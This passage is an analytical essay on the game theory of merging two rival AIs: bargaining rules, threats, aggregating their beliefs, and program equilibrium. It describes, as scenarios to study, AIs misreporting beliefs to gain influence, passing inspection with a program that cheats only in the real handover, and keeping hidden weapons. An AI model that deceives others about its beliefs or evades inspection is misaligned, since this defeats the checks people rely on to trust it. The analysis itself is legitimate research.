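Harsanyi, writing about ethics, thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information we have about the people concerned. More information about the two AIs would not settle their weights in the same way, because neither is trying to be impartial. Each will compare what the successor offers with what it could get by refusing.

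### Bargaining over outcomes

The Nash bargaining solution avoids the problem of units because it picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains. If the thumbtack AI starts counting in boxes of ten, all its possible gains are divided by ten, so the same outcome still has the largest product. The parties can then calculate the weights that would lead a successor to choose that outcome.

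Suppose again that war would destroy a sixth of output, and that the paperclip AI would win with probability 0.6. The paperclip AI expects 0.6 × 250 = 150 clips from war and the thumbtack AI expects 0.4 × 250 = 100 tacks, so the disagreement point is (150, 100).

At the corner, (200, 200), the gains are 50 and 100, and their product is 5,000. Moving to (210, 180) gives gains of 60 and 80, with a product of 4,800, and moving to (190, 205) gives 40 and 105, with a product of 4,200. The corner has the largest product, so the Nash solution is 200 of each even though the paperclip AI is somewhat stronger. The solution is the same for any odds between 40 and 60 per cent, because moving away from the corner in either direction takes twice as much from one side as it gives the other.

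If the paperclip AI had a 0.9 probability of winning a war, the disagreement point would be (225, 25), and the paperclip AI would no longer accept the corner. The Nash solution would move along the edge to (256.25, 87.5), where the gains are 31.25 and 62.5. The successor would turn all of X and 56.25 units of Y into clips, and the remaining 43.75 units of Y into tacks. The thumbtack AI would get 3.5 times what it could expect from war. Even if it were certain to lose, it would get 50 tacks under this rule, because by agreeing it spares the winner a destructive fight.

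These results are much better for the weaker party than weights proportional to each side's odds of winning a war. But they depend on the parties accepting Nash's rule. As in Fearon's model, a paperclip AI able to make one final demand would take nearly all the gain.

### Ties and lotteries

No ordinary choice of weights reliably produces the agreed point, (256.25, 87.5). Below *w* = 2/3 the successor makes 200 of each product, and above 2/3 it makes only clips. At exactly 2/3 it values 1 clip as much as the 2 tacks it could make from the same unit of Y, so it is indifferent between all outcomes on the edge from (200, 200) to (300, 0) and might choose any of them. Even a tiny error in the weight, or a tiny saving from running one kind of factory instead of two, would push it to one end of that edge.

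Armstrong's version of the merged utility function therefore includes a tie-breaker. A simple one is not enough here, because preferring more tacks among tied outcomes sends the successor to (200, 200), and preferring more clips sends it to (300, 0). Reaching the agreed point requires a more specific rule, such as choosing the tied outcome closest to 87.5 tacks.

Vladimir Slepnev, another forum writer on decision theory, proposed that the parties bargain over a probability distribution, then draw the successor's weights from it. In this example, they could give *w* = 0.7 a probability of 0.5625 and *w* = 0.5 a probability of 0.4375. The expected number of clips is 0.5625 × 300 + 0.4375 × 200 = 256.25, and the expected number of tacks is 0.4375 × 200 = 87.5. Whichever weight they draw, the successor has a definite goal and no ties to break.

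For AIs that simply count items, the lottery and the specific tie-breaker are equally good. For an AI with diminishing returns, the lottery is worse, since it has a 56 per cent chance of leaving the thumbtack AI with nothing. But diminishing returns also curve the frontier, and on a curved frontier one set of weights usually picks out one point, so AIs with diminishing returns are less likely to need a lottery.

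Some mergers are impossible without one. In a follow-up to his original message, Dai imagined a paperclip AI and a staple AI that each get a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half each. A successor with equal weights would put everything into whichever goal had the better chance of success, however small the difference. An AI that knew beforehand that its goal had the worse chance would refuse to merge.

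If the two AIs are equally strong, both would accept a roughly even chance that the successor pursues their goal. But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better of the two, so a successor of this kind would not choose to toss the coin. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be able to agree only on a successor that is irrational under standard decision theory. A later reply was that the AIs could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser of the winning goal. This resolves the paradox if the loser still goes through with the merger.

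### Another rule, another answer

Nash had assumed that removing an outcome nobody chose should not change the agreement. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a bargaining rule that drops this assumption. Their rule finds the most each party could gain while leaving the other no worse off than at the disagreement point, then gives each party the same fraction of its own maximum gain.

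With 60–40 odds and a disagreement point of (150, 100), the paperclip AI could get at most 250 clips, a gain of 100, and the thumbtack AI could get at most 225 tacks, a gain of 125. On the frontier, both AIs can get about 61.5 per cent of their largest gains, which leaves them with roughly 211.5 clips and 176.9 tacks. The paperclip AI does better than under Nash's rule, and the thumbtack AI does worse.

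With 90–10 odds, both rules give (256.25, 87.5), because the outcomes that both parties prefer to war now lie along one straight edge, where both rules give the midpoint. In this example, the AIs would therefore have less to argue about when one is much stronger than the other.

The 60–40 result also needs *w* = 2/3, with a tie-breaker or a lottery. So whether fixed weights are enough can depend on which of two respectable bargaining rules is used.

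### Threats

So far the disagreement point has come from the likely result of a war. In 1953 Nash published an extension of his theory in which the parties set this point themselves. Each commits to a threat that it will carry out if talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and Nash's 1950 rule then selects the agreement.

On the edge between (200, 200) and (300, 0), if the disagreement point is *a* clips and *b* tacks, Nash's rule gives the paperclip AI

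clips = (600 + 2*a* − *b*) / 4

The paperclip AI can get more by raising *a*, what it would have after a breakdown. It can also get more by lowering *b*, what its rival would have, even though this wouldn't help it in a breakdown. For example, at 90–10 odds, it could build a weapon that would cut the thumbtack AI's expected tacks after a breakdown from 25 to 0. Even if it never used the weapon, its share of the deal would rise from 256.25 clips to 262.5, and the thumbtack AI's would fall from 87.5 tacks to 75.

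Threats can help the weaker side far more. Suppose the thumbtack AI rigs its territory so that a war would leave the paperclip AI with an expected 125 clips instead of 225, and the thumbtack AI with nothing. The disagreement point becomes (125, 0), and Nash's rule gives 212.5 clips and 175 tacks, which doubles the thumbtack AI's share.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the sequel to Diffractor's post, describes how far this logic goes in games where the parties can pay one another. The disagreement outcome then comes from a contest in which each side maximises its own utility minus its opponent's, so destroying a unit of the opponent's utility is worth as much as gaining a unit of one's own. An AI that expected such a negotiation would have reason to invest beforehand in ways of doing harm, which would bring back part of the waste that mergers are supposed to prevent.

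Extortion is hard to define, which makes it difficult for rational AIs to simply ignore it. A thumbtack AI that says it will fight for its territory is bargaining from a real alternative, while one that plants explosives to get a better deal seems to be extorting. But both are saying what will happen if talks fail, and both may have to act against their immediate interests to keep their word. Slepnev thought that drawing this line was the hardest part of the bargaining problem.

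### Can a bargaining rule resist threats?

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", as a rule that gives threats less influence. In the two-player version with payments, a coin toss decides who has the initiative. That player chooses its action and offers the other slightly more to cooperate than the other could get by responding in its own interest. The other player can then propose the outcome with the largest total value, pay the first what it was going to get, and keep the rest. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

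Suppose one player could build a button that destroys some of the other's utility no matter what the other does. Pressing it would reduce the utility the other must be offered to cooperate, but it would reduce the total available by the same amount. The first player would gain nothing, so it has no reason to build the button.

When the parties are bargaining over a fixed set of outcomes, the disagreement point matters under ROSE only because it limits what each can demand. In the clips-and-tacks example, one first finds the most clips and the most tacks that the two AIs could demand without driving the other to war. A ROSE point is an outcome on the frontier where both fall short of their maximum by the same amount, valued at the weights that lead a successor to that outcome. The results for all three rules are:

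| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 war: (150, 100) | (200, 200) | (211.5, 176.9) | (200, 200) or (218.8, 162.5) |
| 90–10 war: (225, 25) | (256.3, 87.5) | (256.3, 87.5) | (256.3, 87.5) |
| 90–10 war with the rigged territory: (125, 0) | (212.5, 175) | (229.3, 141.5) | (240.6, 118.8) |

Rigging the territory raises the thumbtack AI's share by 87.5 tacks under Nash's rule and by about 31 under ROSE. The threat still helps under ROSE because a paperclip AI with a worse alternative has to tolerate larger demands.

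The top row shows another weakness of ROSE, which is that it can allow more than one answer. One suggestion is to hold a second round of bargaining over which answer to choose. The new disagreement point would give each party the utility it would get from the answer it likes least. Nobody has proved that this always works.

Conditional threats are a more serious problem. A device that destroys the other side's output unconditionally gains its owner nothing, but the owner can still gain by setting it to go off only if the other side refuses a particular demand. Diffractor argues that this gain is limited to roughly what the threatener would get from the demand, however much damage the device would do. This improves on Nash's variable threats, where a more destructive weapon can keep increasing its owner's gain.

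Resisting threats also hurts honest sellers. A commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. Throwing it away earns the baker nothing, so the ROSE price is a cent. The baker could agree on a price before baking, when staying at home is still an option, but AIs that have already spent centuries developing their territories can't go back and agree on terms first.

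### When the parties favour different rules

The AIs may agree about every fact in the example and still disagree about which rule to use. With 60–40 odds, the paperclip AI would prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives it 11.5 more clips, and the thumbtack AI would prefer Nash's, which gives it 23.1 more tacks. After the thumbtack AI has rigged its territory, it has even more reason to defend Nash's rule, while the paperclip AI will want a rule that resists threats.

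If each side builds its preferred rule into its negotiators and refuses anything less, the result is war. War leaves them with (150, 100), and either rule would give both far more. But neither side can show that rationality requires its rule, because the rules rest on different assumptions about what makes a bargain reasonable, and each assumption has some merit.

They could agree on a less destructive fallback, in which each gets what it would get under the other's rule. That is 200 clips for the paperclip AI and 176.9 tacks for the thumbtack AI. This fallback wastes some material, so they can bargain again from there. The remaining improvements lie along a straight edge, where all three rules choose the midpoint, about 205.8 clips and 188.5 tacks, so the dispute over rules ends after two rounds.

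But splitting the difference like this rewards stubbornness. Suppose the paperclip AI claims that a fair rule would give it 250 clips and leave its rival with 100 tacks. The fallback is now (200, 100), and the midpoint of the remaining edge is (225, 150). The paperclip AI has gained about 19 clips by claiming a more extreme idea of fairness.

Yudkowsky suggested a way to keep such claims from benefiting the party that makes them. A party that receives an offer it considers unfair should accept it with a probability just low enough that the other side would have done better by making a fair one. If the thumbtack AI considers (200, 200) fair and is offered (211.5, 176.9), it should accept with a probability slightly below 81 per cent. The paperclip AI then expects slightly less than 200 clips, so it gains nothing from the greedier offer. The thumbtack AI expects about 162 tacks. This leaves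 about a 19 per cent chance of war over a difference of 11.5 clips, even if both sides sincerely believe in their own rules.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, 2024) summarises work on making such failures less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement changes what happens when talks break down so that nobody does worse than before and somebody may do better, without either party having to soften its demands first. The central result is that agents transparent enough to each other each have an incentive to avoid catastrophic bargaining failure. For the two AIs, this could mean replacing the 19 per cent chance of war with a less destructive penalty that deters greedy offers just as well. But each would have to see that the other's program will impose that penalty and will not start the war anyway.

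## What happens when the merging systems disagree about the facts?

The weights in the previous section work as described only if both AIs agree on the probability of every outcome. If the paperclip AI expects a plan to succeed and the thumbtack AI expects it to fail, they will have to choose their joint successor's beliefs as well as its goals.

Dai first proposed, in a note at the end of his July 2008 message, that the new AI would combine the original AIs' priors (the probabilities each starts with) linearly, as it would their utility functions. By September he had found a case where this goes wrong.

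### Why averaging the beliefs fails

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines two AIs that find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Their priors differ, and each considers a different combination 90 per cent likely to be right.

If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI with averaged priors would give each guess a probability of only 0.45. An attempt would be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, less than the dollar is worth elsewhere, so the merged AI would leave the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

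Economists had already shown that the problem is not limited to simple averages. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their beliefs only from the members' beliefs and their values only from the members' values. If such a group must also respect any belief that all its members share and reach Pareto optimal decisions, it has to take its beliefs from a single member. In a merger, the successor might have to use only the paperclip AI's beliefs, and the thumbtack AI would then be giving its resources to a machine that it expects to misjudge the world.

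In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (an early version of an article published in 1995), Mongin (1993) reached a similar result for agents who each judge probabilities for themselves. If the members' beliefs or tastes are varied enough, the requirement to respect unanimous preferences leads to a form of dictatorship. No group can meet a stronger version of the requirement unless its members have identical beliefs or identical tastes. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities.

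### Judging each goal by its owner's beliefs

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, found a different way to combine the parties' beliefs and goals. His paper *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) presents a theorem about which policies are Pareto optimal for a machine that acts on behalf of two parties with different beliefs, when each party uses its own beliefs to evaluate the policy before the machine starts. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell present the same theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).

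Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. An equal split gives each a utility of 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to an equal split.

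No fixed weights produce it. The payoffs are those of the clips-and-tacks example divided by ten, so the robot either splits the cake or gives it all to the same person, whatever the colour. At weights of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but then either Alice or Bob would never get more than half the cake.

Critch's theorem gives the general form of a Pareto optimal policy. After observing *o*, the machine chooses the action *a* that maximises

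*w*₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂[U₂ | *o*, *a*]

P₁(*o*) is the probability party 1 assigned in advance to everything the machine has observed, given the actions the machine took. E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*] is how well party 1's goal would do, according to party 1's beliefs, if the machine now did *a*. The machine therefore judges each goal by its owner's beliefs and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine observed.

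The proof uses the same geometry as the previous section to show that a Pareto optimal policy maximises *w*₁E₁[U₁] + *w*₂E₂[U₂], with each party's expectation taken under its own beliefs. Each expectation is a sum over the machine's possible observations, with the expected utility given each observation multiplied by that observation's probability. The machine can choose a separate response to each observation, so it maximises the terms for each one separately, which gives the formula. If the parties share the same beliefs, P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

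In Dai's example, such a successor would judge each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it. It would value each attempt at 2.7 and try both combinations.

Such a machine acts like an ordinary Bayesian, except that it believes a hidden coin toss decided both how the world works and whose goal is correct. It therefore treats evidence for party 1's view of the world as evidence for party 1's goal too. Critch calls the coin a fiction, but it shows how the machine avoids the impossibility results, which assume that a group's values don't depend on its members' beliefs.

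### Betting future influence

Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI start with weights of 0.5 each. They disagree about how likely a signal is, and the signal has no effect on production, such as a flare from a distant star. The paperclip AI gives it a probability of 0.9 and the thumbtack AI gives it 0.3. If the signal arrives, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to add up to 1.

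If both AIs considered the signals independent, the paperclip AI gave three in a row a probability of 0.729 and the thumbtack AI gave it 0.027. If all three arrive, the weights become about 0.96 and 0.04. The table shows what a successor would build from the two regions if it waited for the signals before starting.

| Signals in a row | Weights (clips, tacks) | Output if every item counts equally | Output if utility is the square root of the number of items |
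|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 200 clips, 200 tacks | 200 clips, 200 tacks |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 300 clips, 0 tacks | 245 clips, 109 tacks |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.10 | 300 clips, 0 tacks | 293 clips, 14 tacks |
| 3 | 0.96, 0.04 | 300 clips, 0 tacks | 299 clips, 2 tacks |

The merger has gradually become domination, on terms that both parties accepted. If the AIs count every item equally, each would prefer even a bet on one signal to a guaranteed 200 of its own item. If the signal had failed to arrive, the thumbtack AI's weight would have risen to 0.875 and the successor would have made 300 tacks. The thumbtack AI therefore expected 0.7 × 300 = 210 tacks from the bet, and the paperclip AI expected 0.9 × 300 = 270 clips.

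Overconfidence greatly reduces an AI's weight under this rule. Suppose the signal arrives in six trials out of ten, halfway between the two predictions. Each signal multiplies the paperclip AI's weight relative to its rival's by 3, but each trial without one divides it by 7. After the ten trials, its weight has fallen to about 0.23.

Staying separate would not necessarily prevent the drift. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies economies in which people trade. In any Pareto optimal allocation, only a person's beliefs and how much they discount the future determine whether their share of consumption lasts or shrinks to nothing in the long run. Traders who can bet on everything reach such allocations, so two AIs that traded freely for long enough could end up with one owning almost everything. The result may not hold in incomplete markets, where people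 cannot insure against every event. AIs that stayed separate and refused to bet could keep their shares.

### Should they want these bets?

The two AIs cannot both be right about the signal. Because of the bet, the successor makes 300 items instead of 400, whatever the signal's true probability. If that probability is 0.5, each AI gets 150 of its product on average, 50 fewer than without the bet.

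The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because people choose the same option for incompatible reasons. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates it with two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel, since each is 85 per cent sure he will win. Both value winning at 1, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. A group agent that averages their beliefs and utilities gives each man an even chance of winning, and values the first man's victory at 0.5 and the second's at −2. The duel's expected value to the group is then −0.75, so the group agent rejects it even though both men want it.

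The same example shows another problem with averaging. The second man is confident mainly because he sees a 70 per cent chance that he has a better weapon. Suppose everyone learns that he does not. If the group had averaged the two men's beliefs before the news and then updated, it would give the first man an 83 per cent chance of winning and narrowly favour the duel. If the men updated first and the group averaged afterwards, it would give the first man a 72 per cent chance and oppose the duel. Two AIs that averaged their beliefs could therefore get a different successor depending on whether they merged before or after a discovery.

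Dietrich avoids this by combining the beliefs in a weighted geometric average, while still adding the utilities. The group then reaches the same beliefs whether the news arrives before or after the merger. The group still rejects the original duel, because his rule has to respect unanimous preferences only when the members also agree on the probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, similarly require the group to follow unanimous preferences only for gambles on events whose probabilities everyone nearly agrees about. This is enough to recover a weighted sum of utilities, but it doesn't determine what the group should believe.

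These rules make sense for a government or an adviser who wants to protect people from their own mistakes, but two rival AIs have no such guardian. If each is still confident in its beliefs after hearing the other's case, both will prefer a successor that accepts the bet to one that refuses it, so that is what they will build. An AI that suspects it is overconfident has a good reason to prefer the restricted rules.

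### Would the loser try to leave?

Critch and Russell note that a contract with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties are still willing to uphold it once they know who has won. In a full merger, the original AIs no longer exist, so no loser is left to withdraw. Withdrawal remains a risk if the thumbtack AI has secretly kept some weapons, or if the original AIs continue to exist alongside the successor.

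Suppose, as before, that the thumbtack AI could expect 100 tacks from a war. Once the signal arrives, it can expect none from the successor, so it will want to fight if it still can.

A smaller bet would remove this temptation. The AIs could agree on 220 clips and 160 tacks if the signal arrives, and 150 clips and 225 tacks if it does not. Neither would get less than the 150 clips or 100 tacks it could expect from war. The paperclip AI would expect 213 clips and the thumbtack AI 205.5 tacks, so both would still prefer this to 200 of each. Both would expect more from the full bet, but they don't trust each other to accept its result.

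Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and looked at how the losing party would view its prospects. The agent moves around a grid representing a frozen lake, and each party wants it to reach a different square. Party 1 believes every move works as intended. Party 2 believes the ice is slippery, so 20 per cent of moves send the agent to the wrong square.

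Desai and colleagues first ran the agent in a world without slipping. It headed for party 2's square until eight moves in a row had succeeded, then turned towards party 1's. Party 1 had been certain that the agent would never slip, while party 2 had given eight straight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so party 1's weight had grown roughly sixfold relative to party 2's. In a second run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move, which permanently reduced party 1's weight to zero. An AI entering such a merger should therefore be very careful about giving anything a probability of zero.

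At each step, the researchers ran 100 simulations of what would happen next if the losing party's beliefs were true. In the first run, party 2 remained optimistic until the agent turned, when its expected reward fell sharply. In the second, party 1 knew after one move that it would get nothing. The researchers recognised that a party in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation, but their simulated parties could not. The experiment confirms that the agent settles bets as the theorem requires in one very small world, but it does not test whether a real AI would accept losing.

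In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one referee doubted that parties, especially human ones, would insist on Pareto optimality, because people often prefer a fair outcome to a more efficient one that favours the other side. Another liked that each party seems to benefit from supplying an accurate model of the world, which would discourage cheating.

That second point does not always hold. Suppose the two AIs have already fixed their starting weights at 0.5, and the paperclip AI reports a probability of 0.62 for the signal when it actually believes 0.9. If the signal arrives, the paperclip AI's weight rises to about 0.67, just enough for the successor to make 300 clips. If the signal does not arrive, its weight falls only to 0.35, and the successor still makes 200 of each product. Based on its actual beliefs, the paperclip AI now expects 290 clips instead of 270. The thumbtack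 AI expects only 140 tacks, so it would demand a larger starting weight if they were still bargaining. Critch lists this incentive to misreport beliefs among the problems his theorem leaves unsolved.

### Would advanced AIs still disagree?

If the AIs came to share the same beliefs, the weights would not change. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior and their final probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Two AIs that could show each other all their evidence might therefore settle most of their factual disputes before merging. But AIs with different designs and training might not start with the same prior. They might disagree most about questions on which neither has much evidence, such as what lies beyond the region they have explored.

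Critch's theorem assumes that each AI knows the other's beliefs and sees no reason to change its own. This is unrealistic if one AI has made observations that the other has not. Critch suggests that the less informed AI might offer some of its weight in exchange for the information. The thumbtack AI might rather have a weight of 0.4 and understand the facts than have a weight of 0.5 and keep losing bets.

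Even AIs with different priors may stop disagreeing as they learn. The drift to 0.96 depended on neither AI changing its prediction, however often it was wrong. Suppose instead that each AI treats its initial prediction as if it were based on ten earlier trials. After three signals in a row, the weights are about 0.94 and 0.06, only slightly less extreme. But if the signal arrives in 60 per cent of a long series of trials, both AIs end up predicting 60 per cent, and the weights settle near 0.29 for the paperclip AI and 0.71 for the thumbtack AI. With fixed predictions, the paperclip AI's weight would have gone to zero.

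A long-lived merger is most likely to become one-sided if the parties hold beliefs that evidence cannot correct, or if one of them loses heavily before it has time to learn.

### Decision procedures "closed under" merging

When a commenter raised Critch's paper under Dai's 2019 post, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that if two AIs with such a procedure merge, their successor uses the same procedure. He thought updateless decision theory might already have this property, in which case Critch's argument would not apply to it, but added that he had not spent much time on the question.

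An agent that follows updateless decision theory uses its original prior to choose a complete policy, and keeps to that policy whatever it later observes. Two such agents could build a successor that maximises *w*₁E₁[U₁] + *w*₂E₂[U₂], where each expectation uses that agent's original prior. This successor can be updateless too. Its makers can give it a single prior by rewriting their disagreement about probabilities as a difference in how much they care about each possible world. For example, someone who thinks a coin is 90 per cent likely to land heads makes the same choices as someone who thinks heads is 50 per cent likely but cares nine times as much about what happens if the coin lands heads as about what happens if it lands tails.

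So Dai seems right that a merger doesn't have to produce a different kind of reasoner. But rewriting the beliefs does not change what the successor does. If the cake is red, the robot still gives all of it to Alice, and after three signals in a row, the thumbtack AI is still left with almost nothing. The weights in the new description stay fixed only because each party's utility function now contains that party's old predictions.

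Updateless reasoning could matter more for how the losing party behaves. An updateless thumbtack AI would still judge the agreement by its original prior, which made the bet a good one, so losing would not by itself give it a reason to break the deal. An AI that updates in the ordinary way would see that its side had lost and would want to renegotiate. Dai also set aside logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things an agent could in principle work out, such as a distant digit of pi. Critch's theorem leaves it out too. AIs with limited computing power would have many disagreements of this sort, and neither proposal explains how a merged AI should handle them.

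## Would adopting a joint utility function be an equilibrium, and could it be enforced?

A joint utility function has no effect until the two AIs adopt it, however well they choose its weights and beliefs. Each would like the other to adopt it, but may not adopt it itself.

### A prisoner's dilemma over goals

Suppose A and B plan to merge by rewriting themselves, so that each adopts the joint function and carries on in its old body. They then play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, A's first:

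| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An AI that cares only about its own payoff defects whatever the other does, so two such AIs get 1 each. An AI that has adopted the sum of the two payoffs as its utility function always cooperates, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other AI cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects.

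If both AIs adopt the sum, each gets 3 by its original standards. If only A adopts it, A cooperates and gets 0, while B defects and gets 5. If neither does, each gets 1. These are the same payoffs as in the table, so choosing a utility function is itself a prisoner's dilemma, and each AI does better by keeping its own. Showing B that it has changed doesn't help A, because B then knows it can safely defect. A also wouldn't want to change back afterwards, since by its new standards a total of 5 is better than a total of 2.

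The result changes when each AI adopts the sum only if the other does too. Two conditional adopters get 3 each. An AI that keeps its own function when facing a conditional adopter gets 1, so neither gains by backing out. Merging is now an equilibrium, although both refusing is still one too.

Economists have studied a similar choice, called strategic delegation, in which someone gains by giving decisions to an agent with different goals. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that the owners of competing firms can gain by rewarding managers for something other than profit. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. Managers who maximise their own firm's profit make 4 units each, and each firm earns 16. If one owner openly offers its manager a bonus of 3 per unit, that manager makes 6 units, the rival cuts back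 to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9 before bonuses. But if both owners choose their best bonus, each firm earns only about 11.5.

The firms would earn 18 each if both managers maximised joint profit and shared production equally. If only one manager maximised joint profit, that manager would produce nothing, because the rival would already be making the 6 units that maximise the total, and the rival would earn 36. So AIs that are free to redesign their goals could each make themselves tougher competitors instead of merging, leaving both worse off.

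Researchers who study the evolution of preferences ask which goals spread when agents act on their goals but multiply according to their actual payoffs. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that if agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which here means mutual defection. Two AIs negotiating once have the same problem, though they aren't an evolving population, because an agreement to adopt a joint utility function if the other does works only if each can tell whether the other has adopted it.

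### Programs that read each other

The theory of program equilibrium shows what could happen if each AI could read the other's code. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes it as a Nash equilibrium of the "meta-game" of choosing programs.

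The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to a 1984 paper. If both AIs submit this program, they get 3 each. An AI that submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because the program then defects.

Two AIs from different developers are very unlikely to have identical code, and even two versions of this program written differently would defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that each would be stuck waiting for proof of what the other will do. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev.

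The proof uses Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The argument has three steps:

1. If the statement were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. The statement would then be true.
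2. The formal system can work this out from the two programs, so it proves that if the statement is provable, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves the statement, and both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot can't be exploited as long as its formal system proves only true statements. Two FairBots can cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, when they use different formal systems. If cooperating means handing control to a joint successor, FairBot hands over control if it can prove that the other system will too.

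An AI that would merge with anyone is in a much worse position. Barasz and colleagues describe another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. Against an AI that merges unconditionally, PrudentBot would get 5 and the other AI would get nothing.

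An AI that merges unless it can prove the other will cheat is also vulnerable. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) pair a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection with one that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. The paper shows that the two must make opposite moves, because swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other. The program that demands proof of cooperation can never be exploited, so it must be the one that defects, while the other cooperates and is exploited. This holds however long both programs are allowed to search for proofs.

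### What the other side can't see

Real AIs might be able to inspect only parts of each other. Duclaux and colleagues also considered programs that receive incomplete information about their opponents. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. They prove that program equilibria without randomisation then have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's equilibria without randomisation, so in the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect.

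Even if A has tested B's program on a thousand cases without reading its code, B can still substitute one that behaves the same in all of them and cheats elsewhere. The tests deter cheating only if B's program can't distinguish them from the real handover. That is hard to arrange for a merger, because being about to receive control of half the universe is strong evidence that the handover is real.

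Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even with full transparency, but simulations by Duclaux and colleagues give some reason to expect cooperation. They simulated populations containing eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common. With full transparency, every population ended up cooperating. When there were ten kinds of program, 97.5 per cent of populations did. Letting programs know more about each other generally increased cooperation. I think this is weak evidence about two AIs that can merge only once, because the simulated populations could try many strategies and abandon the bad ones. The result also depends on which programs the researchers included.

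Under conditional adoption, the AIs must still choose among many possible joint functions. Suppose A proposes using a random signal that both can see, so that both cooperate three times out of four and otherwise A defects while B cooperates. A's expected payoff is then 3.5 and B's is 2.25. Both do better than the 1 they would get if talks failed, so suitable programs could make this deal an equilibrium too. But if A's program accepts only this deal and B's accepts only a deal that gives each of them 3, both programs defect.

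The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, considers this a danger even for very capable systems. Its *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares such systems to two friends who would rather go to a concert together than alone, but disagree about which concert. Once they agree, neither has a reason to cheat, but intelligence alone isn't enough to settle which concert to choose. Any rule for settling the disagreement would favour one of them, as with the bargaining rules compared earlier.

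AIs trained separately may have learned different standards for an acceptable offer. The Center compares this to experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money with another and gets nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. The Center suggests that developers should agree on a rule before their systems become powerful, because they don't yet know which rule would favour them. They could make their systems compatible or build a single joint system from the start. But a deal between developers would bind the AIs only if the developers could control their systems' goals.

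### A die instead of a war

Program equilibrium assumes that the program each player shows is the one that acts. But an AI could show its partner a program that would keep their agreement while a different program controls its weapons. Some agreements therefore need enforcement from outside the code.

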